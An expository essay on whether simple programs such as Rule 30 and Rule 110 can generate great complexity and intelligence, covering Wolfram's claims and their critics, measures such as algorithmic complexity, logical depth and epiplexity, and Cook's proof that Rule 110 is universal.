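# Whether simple programs can generate great complexity: cellular automata, Wolfram's claims and the growth of intelligence

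## Cellular automata and the claims made for them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, all the cells change together, and one fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the current states of nearby cells. Mathematicians devised them around 1950 as a model of self-reproduction, and researchers have since used them to imitate snowflakes, turbulent fluids and the markings on shells. They interest theorists because a very short rule can produce a very intricate pattern.

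Stephen Wolfram, a British-born physicist who founded the company behind the mathematical software Mathematica, built an argument on this contrast in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book of about 1,200 pages. He held that simple programs account for most of the complexity in nature, including living things, and that thinking involves no higher kind of computation than such programs perform. Critics mostly accepted that simple programs could produce the patterns he showed, but rejected much of what he concluded from them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that an intricate pattern is still far from being a mind. The dispute raises the general question of how much must be built into a system at the start for intelligence to develop from it.

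### How a rule gets its number

Wolfram's best-known examples come from the simplest family of cellular automata. The cells lie in a single row, each one black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells in two colours make eight combinations, and a rule sets an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram named them "elementary" cellular automata because no rules of the kind could be simpler, and he numbered them from 0 to 255. A rule's number is its eight outcomes, listed in order from the outcome for 111 down to the outcome for 000 and read as a number in base 2, as Wolfram explains in *More Cellular Automata*.

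| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcomes for Rule 30 are 00011110, which is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2. Those for Rule 110 are 01101110, or 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2. In *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, the mathematician Eric Rowland describes Rule 30 in words: if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, and otherwise takes the opposite colour.

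### Rule 30 from one black cell

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. Only three cells have any black in their neighbourhood. Their neighbourhoods are 001, 010 and 100, and the table gives 1 for each, so the next row is 111. In that row the neighbourhoods, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more steps by the same method give:

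```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

After several hundred steps the pattern is a wide triangle, with diagonal bands down the left side and a disorderly texture full of white triangles of many sizes across the rest. The border between the two regions drifts left by about 0.252 cells a step, according to Wolfram's note *Rule 30*. In the disorderly part, a run of *n* white cells appears with a probability close to 2⁻ⁿ, as one would expect from tossing a coin.

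Some order remains near the edges. Every diagonal parallel to an edge eventually repeats. On the left, the cycles lengthen very slowly with depth. A cycle of 16 first appears 400 cells in, and a cycle of 32 first appears 87,867 cells in. On the right, they lengthen much faster. Rowland proved that a small piece of the starting row reappears at the right-hand edge at row 2ⁿ, so the pattern begins again there for a while. But the piece grows only roughly in proportion to *n*, while the row doubles in width each time *n* increases by one.

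Researchers have studied the column directly under the first black cell most closely. It begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram ran statistical tests on its first million cells and found no repetition and no meaningful departure from randomness. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019), which offered prizes for solving the open problems about the column, reports 500,025,038 black cells among the column's first billion. A billion fair coin flips would land at least that far from an even split about one time in nine, so the excess is no sign of a hidden pattern.

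Nobody has proved that the column never falls into a cycle. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the easiest case, a column that settles permanently on one colour, but not longer cycles. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses a check of the first 131,072 cells to show that a finite-state machine would need at least 8,191 states to generate the column from the binary digits of the step number, lowest digit first. That is strong evidence against a simple hidden pattern, but the randomness people have observed in Rule 30 is still unproved.

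### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Starting from a single black cell, it produces the rows 1, 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001. In every row whose number is a power of two (counting the first as row 0), only the two end cells are black, and each starts a new copy of the pattern. The result is triangles nested inside triangles. The pattern is intricate, but anyone who knows the principle can write down a distant row without working through the rows before it. No one has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30.

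Starting from one black cell, Rule 110 grows only to the left (1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111), and over thousands of steps it produces a regular background of small white triangles that repeats every seven steps. Against this background Wolfram found localized structures, some stationary and others moving left or right at various speeds. Each is simple by itself, but when two collide, one may pass through the other with a slight delay, or the collision may produce many new structures. The pattern grown from a single black cell took 2,780 steps to reduce to essentially one structure, and Wolfram knew of no sure way to learn this except to run the rule. Matthew Cook, then his research assistant, later used such moving structures as components in a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation.

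### The four classes

So far every pattern has grown from a single black cell. Wolfram also started automata from random rows, looked at thousands of the resulting pictures, and sorted the behaviour into four classes. His *Four Classes of Behavior* dates this scheme to 1983. The rule numbers here come from an early table of his, *Cellular Automaton Properties*.

- Class 1: almost every starting row ends in the same uniform state (Rules 0, 8 and 136).
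- Class 2: the row settles into separate simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps (Rules 4, 37, 56 and 73).
- Class 3: the pattern looks random at large, though small triangles and similar features keep appearing (Rules 18, 45 and 146).
- Class 4: localized structures form, move about and interact in complicated ways (Rule 110).

The classes also differ in how far a change to one starting cell spreads. In class 1 the change dies out, and in class 2 it stays within a small region. Under Rule 30, which belongs to class 3, the change spreads to the right at one cell per step forever.

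The classes describe how rules behave from random starts, which can differ from how they behave from a single cell. Rule 90 produces the orderly pattern above from a single cell, but it belongs in class 3 because it turns a random row into another random row.

Wolfram says that he first sorted the pictures by eye. He adds that more precise properties, measured later, mostly agreed with the sorting, and he compares this to the way people told solids from liquids before they knew the physics. He also shows a few borderline automata that land in different classes under different definitions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is much harsher in his review of the book, *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*. He writes that nobody ever made the scheme precise and that it has proved basically worthless for understanding what automata do. (Lawyers for Wolfram's company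 once threatened to sue Shalizi and his co-authors over a citation, and he warns his readers that he is not disinterested.) The classes are still a convenient vocabulary, and the argument about intelligence doesn't depend on their being more than that.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself. A suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam in 1951 led him to move the problem onto a two-dimensional grid. By 1953 he had designed an automaton with 29 states per cell and outlined a configuration of some 200,000 cells that would reproduce itself. Arthur Burks filled in the details in the early 1960s. The next automaton to become famous was John Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical recreation. Each cell is either alive or dead, and its state at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Martin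 Gardner described the game in *Scientific American* in October 1970, and enthusiasts spent years collecting the patterns that move, blink and collide on its grid.

Wolfram took up the subject in 1981. His first paper on it, *Statistical Mechanics of Cellular Automata* (1983), introduced the elementary rules and their numbers, and *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984) set out the four classes. He then spent several years on Mathematica, went back to his experiments in 1991, and published the book in 2002.

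A dispute arose at once over how much of this was new. Wolfram writes that, despite many hints over several centuries, the basic phenomenon "was never discovered before". He means that very simple programs, started in very simple states, quite generally produce complex behaviour. Shalizi replies that this idea had driven mathematical logic and computer science since Alan Turing. He adds that Herbert Simon explained its importance for psychology and society in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), and that the ecologist Robert May published a well-known paper in *Nature* in the 1970s on the complicated dynamics of a simple equation. By the early 1980s, he says, the idea was everywhere.

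Wolfram acknowledges precursors, including the primes and the digits of pi. *Some Historical Notes* describes how, between 1956 and 1959, Solomon Golomb ran electronic circuits very similar to Rule 30 for use in jamming-resistant radio control, but studied mainly how long they took to repeat. Wolfram argues that such cases remained curiosities because there was no framework for them. That is fair to Golomb's circuits but hard to reconcile with May or Simon, who published general lessons drawn from simple rules. The systematic experiment does seem to be Wolfram's own. He ran all 256 of the simplest rules, looked at every one, and found that even a program this small, started from one black cell, can produce output that looks random.

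### Five claims

Priority matters for credit and hardly at all for whether the conclusions are true. There the trouble is that both admirers and critics tend to treat as one thesis what are really five:

1. Simple rules can behave in complex ways.
2. Rules that do so are common.
3. Most systems that look complex perform equally sophisticated computations.
4. The complexity of living things owes little to natural selection.
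5. The core of human-like thinking needs only simple rules.

Rule 30 is enough to show that simple rules can behave in complex ways, if "complex" means intricate to the eye and irregular under statistical tests, because a claim that something can happen needs only one example. A reader can accept this claim without accepting the other four.

How common such rules are depends on what one counts. Wolfram reports that, starting from one black cell, about two-thirds of the 256 elementary rules give patterns that never grow beyond a fixed size, and only about 14%, or some 36 rules, give anything more complicated than repetition. Of these, 24 produce nested patterns like Rule 90's, which leaves about a dozen, or one in twenty of all the elementary rules. The proportion is higher in a related family, in which each cell's next colour depends on how many of five cells are black. In a note headed *Code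 10*, Wolfram counts 13 random-looking rules out of 64 in this family. He also found complex behaviour in all three other kinds of program he ran, which were simple Turing machines, register machines and programs that rewrite strings of text, though sometimes only after a long series of dull cases. Most small programs behave simply, but "common" is fair if it means that a patient search soon finds a complex one.

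The claim of equal sophistication is Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, and it concerns what a system computes rather than how it looks. He grants in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that it might not be true. Pictures alone cannot support it, because behaviour that looks random can come from a very easy computation. Started from a random row, Rule 90 looks as disordered as anything in class 3, yet after 2ⁿ steps the colour of each cell depends on just two cells of the starting row, the ones 2ⁿ places to its left and right.

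For living things, the question is how complexity actually arose, rather than how it could have. In *Introduction to A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram reasons that human engineers keep to programs whose results they can foresee, that nature is presumably under no such constraint, and that complexity in nature is therefore almost inevitable. This is a decent reason to expect intricate forms to arise easily. But an eye also works, and showing that working organs arise easily would require separate evidence.

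Wolfram argues that if no computation is more sophisticated than the ordinary kind, then ordinary computation must be enough for artificial intelligence. He says this idea led him to start work on Wolfram|Alpha, his company's question-answering system. If he is right, the argument settles what sort of machinery a mind requires, but leaves open how long the program has to be and what process could have written it. Someone could fully accept computational equivalence and still believe that the shortest program for a human-like mind is many millions of lines long.

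## How complexity is measured, and how much a simple program makes

Wolfram calls Rule 30 complex because its pattern looks intricate and its centre column passes tests of randomness. According to Shalizi, Wolfram's whole book relies on those two criteria. He finds it astonishing that Wolfram gives no quantitative measure of complexity and ignores the ones others had developed. He adds that whether a picture is visually interesting depends as much on the human visual system as on the picture.

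This matters because the existing measures disagree enormously about Rule 30. By the best-known measure, the trillionth row of its pattern is hardly more complex than a row of solid white. By another, which counts the work needed to produce a row, it may be about a trillion times as complex. So how much complexity a short program can generate depends on the measure.

### The shortest description

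The algorithmic complexity of an object, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. A row of a million white cells has low complexity, because a short program can print "white" a million times. A row of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that lists every toss. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another.

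Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than itself.

The rows of a cellular automaton are among the rare exceptions. Consider a program that reads eight bits as a rule table, reads a number *t*, starts from one black cell, applies the rule *t* times and prints the result. Apart from the eight bits and the number, this program is always the same, so its length is a constant *c*. Therefore

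K(row *t*) ≤ 8 + log₂ *t* + *c*

A more elaborate starting row raises the bound by the number of bits needed to describe it. The bound is a case of a general inequality, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which means that a deterministic procedure can add no more algorithmic complexity than its own description contains, plus a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the inequality at length.

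After 10¹² steps, an elementary rule has produced a row of about 2 × 10¹² cells. To specify that row, the step count takes 40 bits in base 2, plus about a dozen to mark where it ends, and the rule takes eight. A constant number of bits covers the code for running the automaton, which is a line or two in a modern language. The full description of the row is therefore shorter than this paragraph. Running the automaton for twice as long adds one bit. It would have to run for roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to produce a row with an algorithmic complexity of a million bits.

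Shalizi mistakenly says that anything that passes randomness tests cannot have very low algorithmic complexity, citing a theorem of Per Martin-Löf. The theorem applies only to sequences that pass every test a computer could carry out, however slowly, and Wolfram ran only a few fast statistical tests. Rule 30 is a counterexample to Shalizi's claim, because the first *n* cells of its centre column pass those tests, yet a program of about log₂ *n* bits plus a constant prints them. Under Martin-Löf's definition, a sequence is random only if, for every *n*, the shortest program that prints its first *n* digits is at least *n* bits long, minus a fixed constant, so no sequence that a program can generate is random.

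It is nearly impossible to prove that an object has no short description, though it is easy to prove that it has one. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string's algorithmic complexity exceeds it. Finzi and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand bits for typical machines. So nobody could prove that a complete description of a human brain has no program of, for example, 100,000 bits. Wolfram's more ambitious hopes therefore can't be refuted on these grounds, but that is no reason to believe them, since nearly all long strings have no such program.

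### Logical depth

Algorithmic complexity ignores running time. Two programs of equal length count the same, even if one finishes in a second and the other needs a billion years. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called logical depth, which is the time a shortest, or nearly shortest, program takes to produce an object. Including nearly shortest programs prevents a program that is one bit shorter but vastly slower than the others from determining the depth alone.

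A row of coin tosses is shallow, because the shortest program for it contains the whole row and just copies it out. A white row is shallow too. An object is deep only when it has a description much shorter than itself and every such description takes a long time to unpack.

Rule 30 looks like a good candidate for a program whose rows can quickly grow in depth while their algorithmic complexity barely increases. The rows above row *t* contain 1 + 3 + 5 + … cells, which add up to *t*², so running the rule directly takes about *t*² updates. Each doubling of *t* quadruples the work but adds only one bit to the row's description.

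| Row of about 2 × 10¹² cells | Program length, beyond a constant | Steps a known program of that length takes |
|---|---|---|
| All white | about 40 bits | about 10¹² |
| Coin tosses | about 2 × 10¹² bits | about 10¹² |
| Rule 90 from one black cell | about 50 bits | under 10¹⁴ |
| Rule 30 from one black cell | about 50 bits | about 10²⁴ |

Rule 90 comes out far shallower than Rule 30 because a program can take a shortcut, working out the colour of any cell from the binary digits of the step number and the cell's position. The figure for Rule 30 is only an upper limit, and a better short program might lower it. Better methods do exist near the edge of the pattern. On the eighth diagonal from the right-hand edge, where the colours repeat every 32 steps, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* gives a formula that finds the colour at any step from three checks on the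 step number's binary digits. However, each diagonal needs its own formula, and constructing one takes extra work. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so no single formula of this kind covers it. Rule 30's row may be very deep, but nobody has proved it.

Logical depth comes closer than description length to what people usually mean when they call an organism complex, because it measures how much unavoidable work went into producing something. But a deep object can be useless. The quadrillionth row of Rule 30 might take more work to produce than anything humans have computed, and it would still serve no purpose. Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, which adds a condition that logical depth lacks.

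### Measures that set randomness aside

Another complaint about algorithmic complexity is that coin tosses get the top score, although nobody would call them organized. One remedy is to split the description of an object into a regular part and a random part, and count only the regular part. A formal version, called sophistication, dates from 1988. It is the length of the shortest description of a set of strings in which the object is a typical member, meaning that picking it out takes about as many bits as picking out any other. Coin tosses score low because they are typical of the set of all strings of their length, which has a very short description. A white row also scores low, because the set can contain just that row, which takes few bits to describe. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used the same split to define "effective complexity" as the length of a description of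 an object's regularities.

These measures give low scores to both order and randomness, as intended, but also to everything an elementary automaton produces from a simple start. The set containing only row *t* is always available, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the row. The score therefore cannot go much above the 50 or so bits plus a constant, whatever the row looks like, and Rule 110's colliding structures score about as low as stripes. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the general point with the mixing of two fluids, whose swirls look extremely intricate but might have a short description for anyone with unlimited computing time. They add that, because of Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication.

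James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a different measure, statistical complexity, which is the amount of information about the past that the best possible predictor of a sequence-generating process must keep in memory. It is zero for a fair coin, because past tosses don't help predict the next one, and also zero for an endless run of white cells. A strict alternation of black and white requires one bit, to record which colour came last, and a cycle of 1,024 distinct positions requires ten bits. Researchers estimate statistical complexity from data by grouping pasts that lead to the same forecast.

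The measured statistical complexity depends on what the predictor can see and work out. Someone who sees only the centre column of Rule 30 and finds no pattern in it will treat it as coin tosses and put its complexity at zero. If they knew the rule, they could forecast the column perfectly, but the direct method would require remembering a row that grows wider at every step.

### What a limited observer can learn

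Finzi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, make this dependence on the observer part of the definition. They start with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by the inequality above, the trained network contains hardly any more information than they do. Yet it plays at a superhuman level and takes up megabytes. They trace the paradox to the assumption that an observer has unlimited time to compute. For anyone with a real computer, knowing how to run AlphaZero is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours.

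Their measure is "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. One fixes a time limit *T* and considers only programs that run within it and assign probabilities to the possible data. The best program P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of P*, which is roughly the amount of structure worth learning for a limited observer. The second term for P*, called time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

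A secure pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no reasonably fast test can tell from coin tosses. The output has low algorithmic complexity because the program and its key are short. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as possible and its epiplexity is nearly zero, as one would expect, since there is nothing to learn without the key. No one has proved that such generators exist, though modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. Finzi and colleagues' proof that high epiplexity exists is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they show only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length. The evidence for large values comes from experiments.

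Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. In the simpler method, epiplexity is roughly the area under the learning curve: the prediction error at each stage of training, minus the final error, added up over the whole run. If a network never improves, the area is zero, and if it learns everything at once, the area is small. The area is large only when the network keeps improving for a long time. The researchers concede that this method isn't rigorous. They also use a slower method that produces an encoding of the trained network. The simpler estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in a similar order.

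They tried the idea on three elementary cellular automata. Each example paired a random row of 64 cells with the row that the rule produced 48 steps later. Language models learned to predict the later row from the earlier one, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

- Rule 15 (class 2) gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so 48 steps just slide the row 48 places to the right. The models learned this almost at once. Both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
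- Rule 30 (class 3) defeated the models, which made no progress. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was about zero.
- Rule 54 (class 4) was partly predictable, and the models kept improving as they received more computing power. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity high.

That puts a number on something Wolfram had judged by eye, the difference between behaviour that merely looks random and behaviour with structures in it. But it covers only one rule from each class, and the scores depend on the observer as much as on the rule. In a separate experiment, the same team ran Rule 30 for only eight steps, and a network learned to predict the outcome as well as anyone could, though working backwards from the outcome to the start remained hard. The length of the earlier run seems to have made Rule 30 too hard to predict. Rule 54's high score also depends on the observer. An observer with ample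 time could ignore the moving structures and simply apply the eight-bit rule 48 times, leaving almost nothing to learn.

Finzi and colleagues also note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Still, of all these measures, it makes the best sense of the claim that a simple program can create something new. Such a program can't create anything new in the algorithmic sense, but it can produce structure that observers, who are all limited, have to learn piece by piece.

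### A program that prints everything

If a simple program only has to produce a mind eventually, the requirement is trivial to meet. A few lines of code can print every string of bits, shortest first (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). Any computer file is a string of bits, so if a complete description of a human brain can be written as a file, the program will eventually print it, along with a description of every other possible mind.

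The description of the mind is hard to find because the program prints all 2ⁿ − 2 shorter strings before the first string of *n* bits. A string of only 300 bits, less than a line of text, comes after more than 10⁹⁰ others, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Knowing a string's position on the list doesn't make the search easier, because the position contains the same information as the string. For example, the string 101 is twelfth on the list. Adding one gives 13, which in base 2 is 1101, the original string with a 1 in front. This works for every string, so anyone who could supply the position of the mind's description would already have the description.

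The place can sometimes be named more briefly, but only if the string has a short program of its own. The list and the place together are enough to print the string, so naming the place takes at least as many bits as the string's algorithmic complexity, minus a constant. If a mind has a short program, that is a remarkable fact about minds, and it does not depend on the list.

Another version runs the descriptions instead of printing them. A short program can run every possible program in turn, giving each a slice of its time, and some of those programs may be minds. But longer programs have to get smaller slices. In the standard arrangement, a program of *n* bits gets about one part in 2ⁿ of the time, so it is slowed by the same enormous factor.

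The same reasoning puts a limit on Rule 30. Wolfram thinks it is a reasonable guess that the centre column is "normal", meaning that every block of cells of a given length turns up equally often in the long run. If he is right, the column contains every finite string, including the description of every mind, but a typical string of *n* bits first appears after something like 2ⁿ steps. A block elsewhere in the pattern can be specified by its row, its position in the row and its length. If the block's shortest description takes 1,000 bits, the row and position must supply nearly all of them, so the block can't appear until around row 2⁵⁰⁰, or somewhat earlier allowing for the constant. A more elaborate starting row could produce the block sooner, but the starting row would then be supplying the information.

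So the claim that a simple program contains something is nearly worthless without the number of steps the program needs to produce it and the number of bits needed to pick it out from everything else the program produces. If a process is supposed to lead from a simple start to intelligence, both numbers have to be small, or someone has to explain where the missing information comes from.

### The Rule 30 prizes

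The estimates for Rule 30 depend on facts about it that nobody has proved. Wolfram has offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white each make up half of it in the long run, and whether finding the colour of the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. Running the rule takes about *n*² updates, so even if the answer to the last question is yes, a much faster method could still exist.

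Most of the progress has been on repetition. In 1986, the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Rule 30 can be run sideways, because a cell's colour, its next colour and its right neighbour's colour together determine the colour of its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both repeated, everything to their left would have to repeat too, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single cell. Nobody has found a way to make the argument work with only one column.

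*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, the 2026 paper that ruled out a column settling on a single colour, also gives a sharp limit on how long a column can keep its initial colour. If all the black cells in the starting row lie within *w* places of the column, the limit is *w* + 2 rows. The paper explains that the method doesn't extend to a column that alternates between black and white. No fixed limit of this sort exists for such a column, because a wide enough starting row can keep the alternation going for any number of rows. *Diagonal Periods* proves that the cycles along the diagonals grow without limit as one moves in from either edge, but this doesn't settle what happens in the centre.

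The centre column of Rule 30 has run for a billion steps without repeating, but that doesn't rule out repetition later. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 250 steps and then stays at one colour for at least the next million. He strongly suspects that nothing like this happens in Rule 30, but he knows of no way to be sure.

If every cell of Rule 30's starting row is set by an independent fair coin toss, then each cell is black with probability exactly one half at every later step. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states this result, but its proof contains an error. It combines a fair random bit with another bit by "exclusive or" (1 if the two differ, 0 if they match) and assumes that the outcome is fair even when the two bits are linked. That assumption is false, since a bit combined with itself always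 gives 0. The result is still true because Rule 30 can run sideways, which means that every block of *n* cells has exactly four possible predecessors of *n* + 2 cells, so a row of fair coin tosses turns into another row of fair coin tosses. As the paper notes, this does not answer the prize question about the balance of black and white, which concerns a start from a single black cell, with no randomness.

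Papers from 2026 still treat the questions about Rule 30 as open. That may be more because it is hard to prove anything about the long-run statistics of one fixed sequence than because Rule 30 is especially deep. The digits of pi present a similar difficulty. Mathematicians have known since the 1760s that the digits never settle into a repeating pattern, but still nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often.

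### Why no procedure can sort every automaton

In 1988 Karel Culik and Sheng Yu gave exact definitions of Wolfram's four classes, based on what happens to starting rows in which only finitely many cells differ from the background. Shalizi's remark that nobody ever made the classes precise is therefore not quite right. Culik and Yu also proved that no algorithm can determine the class of every cellular automaton.

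The difficulty goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. An automaton with enough states per cell can imitate any program. Roughly speaking, one can build it so that its activity dies out if the program stops and continues if it doesn't. A method that always identified an automaton's class would therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

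The theorem rules out a general method for classifying every member of the infinite family of cellular automata, with any number of states. It therefore also rules out any formula for how long one would have to watch an automaton before its class was certain. It doesn't prevent anyone from working out the class of a particular rule, and for the 256 elementary rules a correct table of their classes must exist, even if nobody can prove every entry.

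## How Rule 110 carries out any computation

Culik and Yu's theorem depends on automata with enough states per cell to imitate any computer program. Rule 110 has only two states per cell, but it can also imitate any program if someone prepares the right starting row. Computer scientists call this ability universal computation.

### Proof by imitation

In 1936, Turing imagined a simple machine to define what a procedure can compute. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Most computer scientists accept that such machines can do anything a person or computer could by following fixed instructions.

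Turing also described a single machine that can imitate all the others. Its tape holds a coded copy of another machine's table, along with that machine's input. As Neary (2008) explains in *Small universal Turing machines*, simulating this one machine is therefore enough to simulate every Turing machine. Later proofs likewise establish that a new system is universal by showing that it can imitate one already proved universal.

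Rule 110 lacks a Turing machine's head and table of states, so Matthew Cook's proof links the two through two intermediate systems. A tag system imitates the Turing machine, a cyclic tag system imitates the tag system, and Rule 110 imitates the cyclic tag system. Cook worked out most of the proof in 1994. In 2000, Wolfram's company took him to court over an earlier conference talk, which it considered a breach of his non-disclosure agreement, and obtained an order that kept his paper out of the conference proceedings. Cook published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

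### From a Turing machine to a tag system

The logician Emil Post invented tag systems in the 1920s. A tag system works on a word, which is just a string of symbols. At each step it removes a fixed number of symbols from the front and adds a block at the end, and the first symbol removed determines which block. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, mentions a small one by Liesbeth De Mol. It removes two symbols at a time and has three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. Starting from three As, it gives:

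```
AAA → ACY → YCY → YAAA → AAAAA
```

Three As have become five. If the process continues, the next words made up only of As have eight, four, two and one As. The system halves the number of As, *x*, when it is even and replaces it with (3*x* + 1)/2 when it is odd, although its rules don't mention numbers. An even number of As pair off exactly, so the system then reads only Cs, but when the number is odd, the last A pairs off with the first C and the system reads Ys instead.

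In 1964 John Cocke and Marvin Minsky used the same effect to imitate Turing machines. If the machine's tape contains only 0s and 1s, the digits to the left of the head form one binary number and those to the right form another, each with its least significant digit nearest the head. When the head moves right, the left number doubles and gains the digit just written, while the right number halves. The remainder is the next digit the head reads. The tag system represents each number by a run of that many identical symbols, and it detects the remainder from the symbol it lands on next.

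This works but takes an enormous amount of space. Forty binary digits can represent a number over a trillion, so forty cells of tape can become a run of more than a trillion symbols.

### Cyclic tag systems

In a tag system, the first symbol selects which of several blocks to add at the end. Cook devised the cyclic tag system to be easier for moving structures to imitate. It works on words made of 1s and 0s and goes through a fixed list of blocks in order, returning to the top after the last. At each step, the system removes the first symbol and adds the current block at the end if that symbol is 1, or nothing if it is 0. It then moves on to the next block in either case.

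With the two blocks 11 and 10, and the starting word 1, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Current block | Symbol removed | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 110 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1011 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 01110 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 1110 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 11010 |
| 7 | 11 | 1 | 101011 |

*A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) mistakenly states that it is impossible to decide whether this example ever ends. The words after steps 3, 7 and 13 are 1011, 101011 and 10101011, and each pass through the word adds another 10. After *k*² + *k* + 1 steps, the word is *k* copies of 10 followed by 11, so the process never ends. In *Cyclic Tag Systems*, Wolfram shows two other short lists whose words grow longer on average, with fluctuations that look random in many respects.

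A cyclic tag system can imitate any tag system by encoding its symbols as 0s and 1s. For De Mol's system, write A as 100, C as 010 and Y as 001. The list then has six blocks: 010001 (the code for CY), 100 (A), 100100100 (AAA) and three empty ones. The starting word AAA becomes 100100100. Its first digit is 1, so the block for CY is added to the end. The next two digits are 0s, so they add nothing. The three digits after that meet only empty blocks, so they are deleted without effect, just as the second symbol of each pair is in the original. Six steps leave 100010001, which is ACY, the word that the tag system reached in one step.

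### Moving structures as data, clock and instructions

The last stage is to build a cyclic tag system out of the localized structures that travel across Rule 110's regular background. Wolfram, in *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton*, and Cook describe three groups of them:

- The data stay in the middle. Four stationary structures represent each symbol of the current word, and the gaps between them distinguish a 1 from a 0.
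- The instructions arrive from the right in an endless procession of left-moving structures. These spell out the list of blocks again and again, with a separator in front of each block.
- The clock consists of widely spaced pulses that arrive from the left.

The word runs from right to left, so its first symbol is nearest the instructions. A step begins when a separator hits that symbol and destroys it. The collision leaves behind a structure that lets the next block through if the symbol was a 1, or one that absorbs the block if it was a 0.

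A block that gets through keeps moving left. Wolfram explains that each of its symbols shrinks from twelve structures to four on the way in, but the spacing still distinguishes 1s from 0s. These structures pass through the rest of the data without disturbing it. Beyond the far end of the word, they collide with a clock pulse and become four stationary structures, which form a new symbol at the end of the word. The next separator then clears away whatever the previous one left behind, and the cycle starts again.

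Most of the difficulty lay in the timing. When a separator destroys a symbol, it also releases two stray structures, which must pass through all the data and every clock pulse without damaging them. Cook shows that whether a left-moving structure passes through a pulse or turns into data depends only on the distance between them, counted modulo six. His first design, in February 1994, used a different collision and could not have worked, because the spacings had to satisfy an equation with an odd number on one side and an even number on the other. He found and fixed the fault within weeks. The final design requires the length of every block to be a multiple of six, but padding with extra 0s and empty blocks can bring any cyclic tag system into that form.

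Rule 110 never stops, so the construction marks the end of a computation with a particular sequence of cells. When the Turing machine halts, the word stops receiving new blocks, and a clock pulse eventually hits the data. The collision produces the sequence 01101001101000, which appears only in that case. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, so none can determine for every starting row whether this sequence will ever appear.

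Wolfram Science's *History of universality in 1D cellular automata*, a note to Wolfram's book, acknowledges that a few errors may remain in the proof's elaborate details. Cook has since published complete instructions for converting a Turing machine into a starting row, including a check of each kind of collision that can occur. He reports that simulations following these instructions run without problems.

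### Where the program sits

The rule and the ways in which structures collide stay the same whichever program Rule 110 runs. Wolfram points out that only the arrangement of the structures entering the pattern changes. That arrangement is the starting row, which has a central section with one section repeated forever to its left and another to its right.

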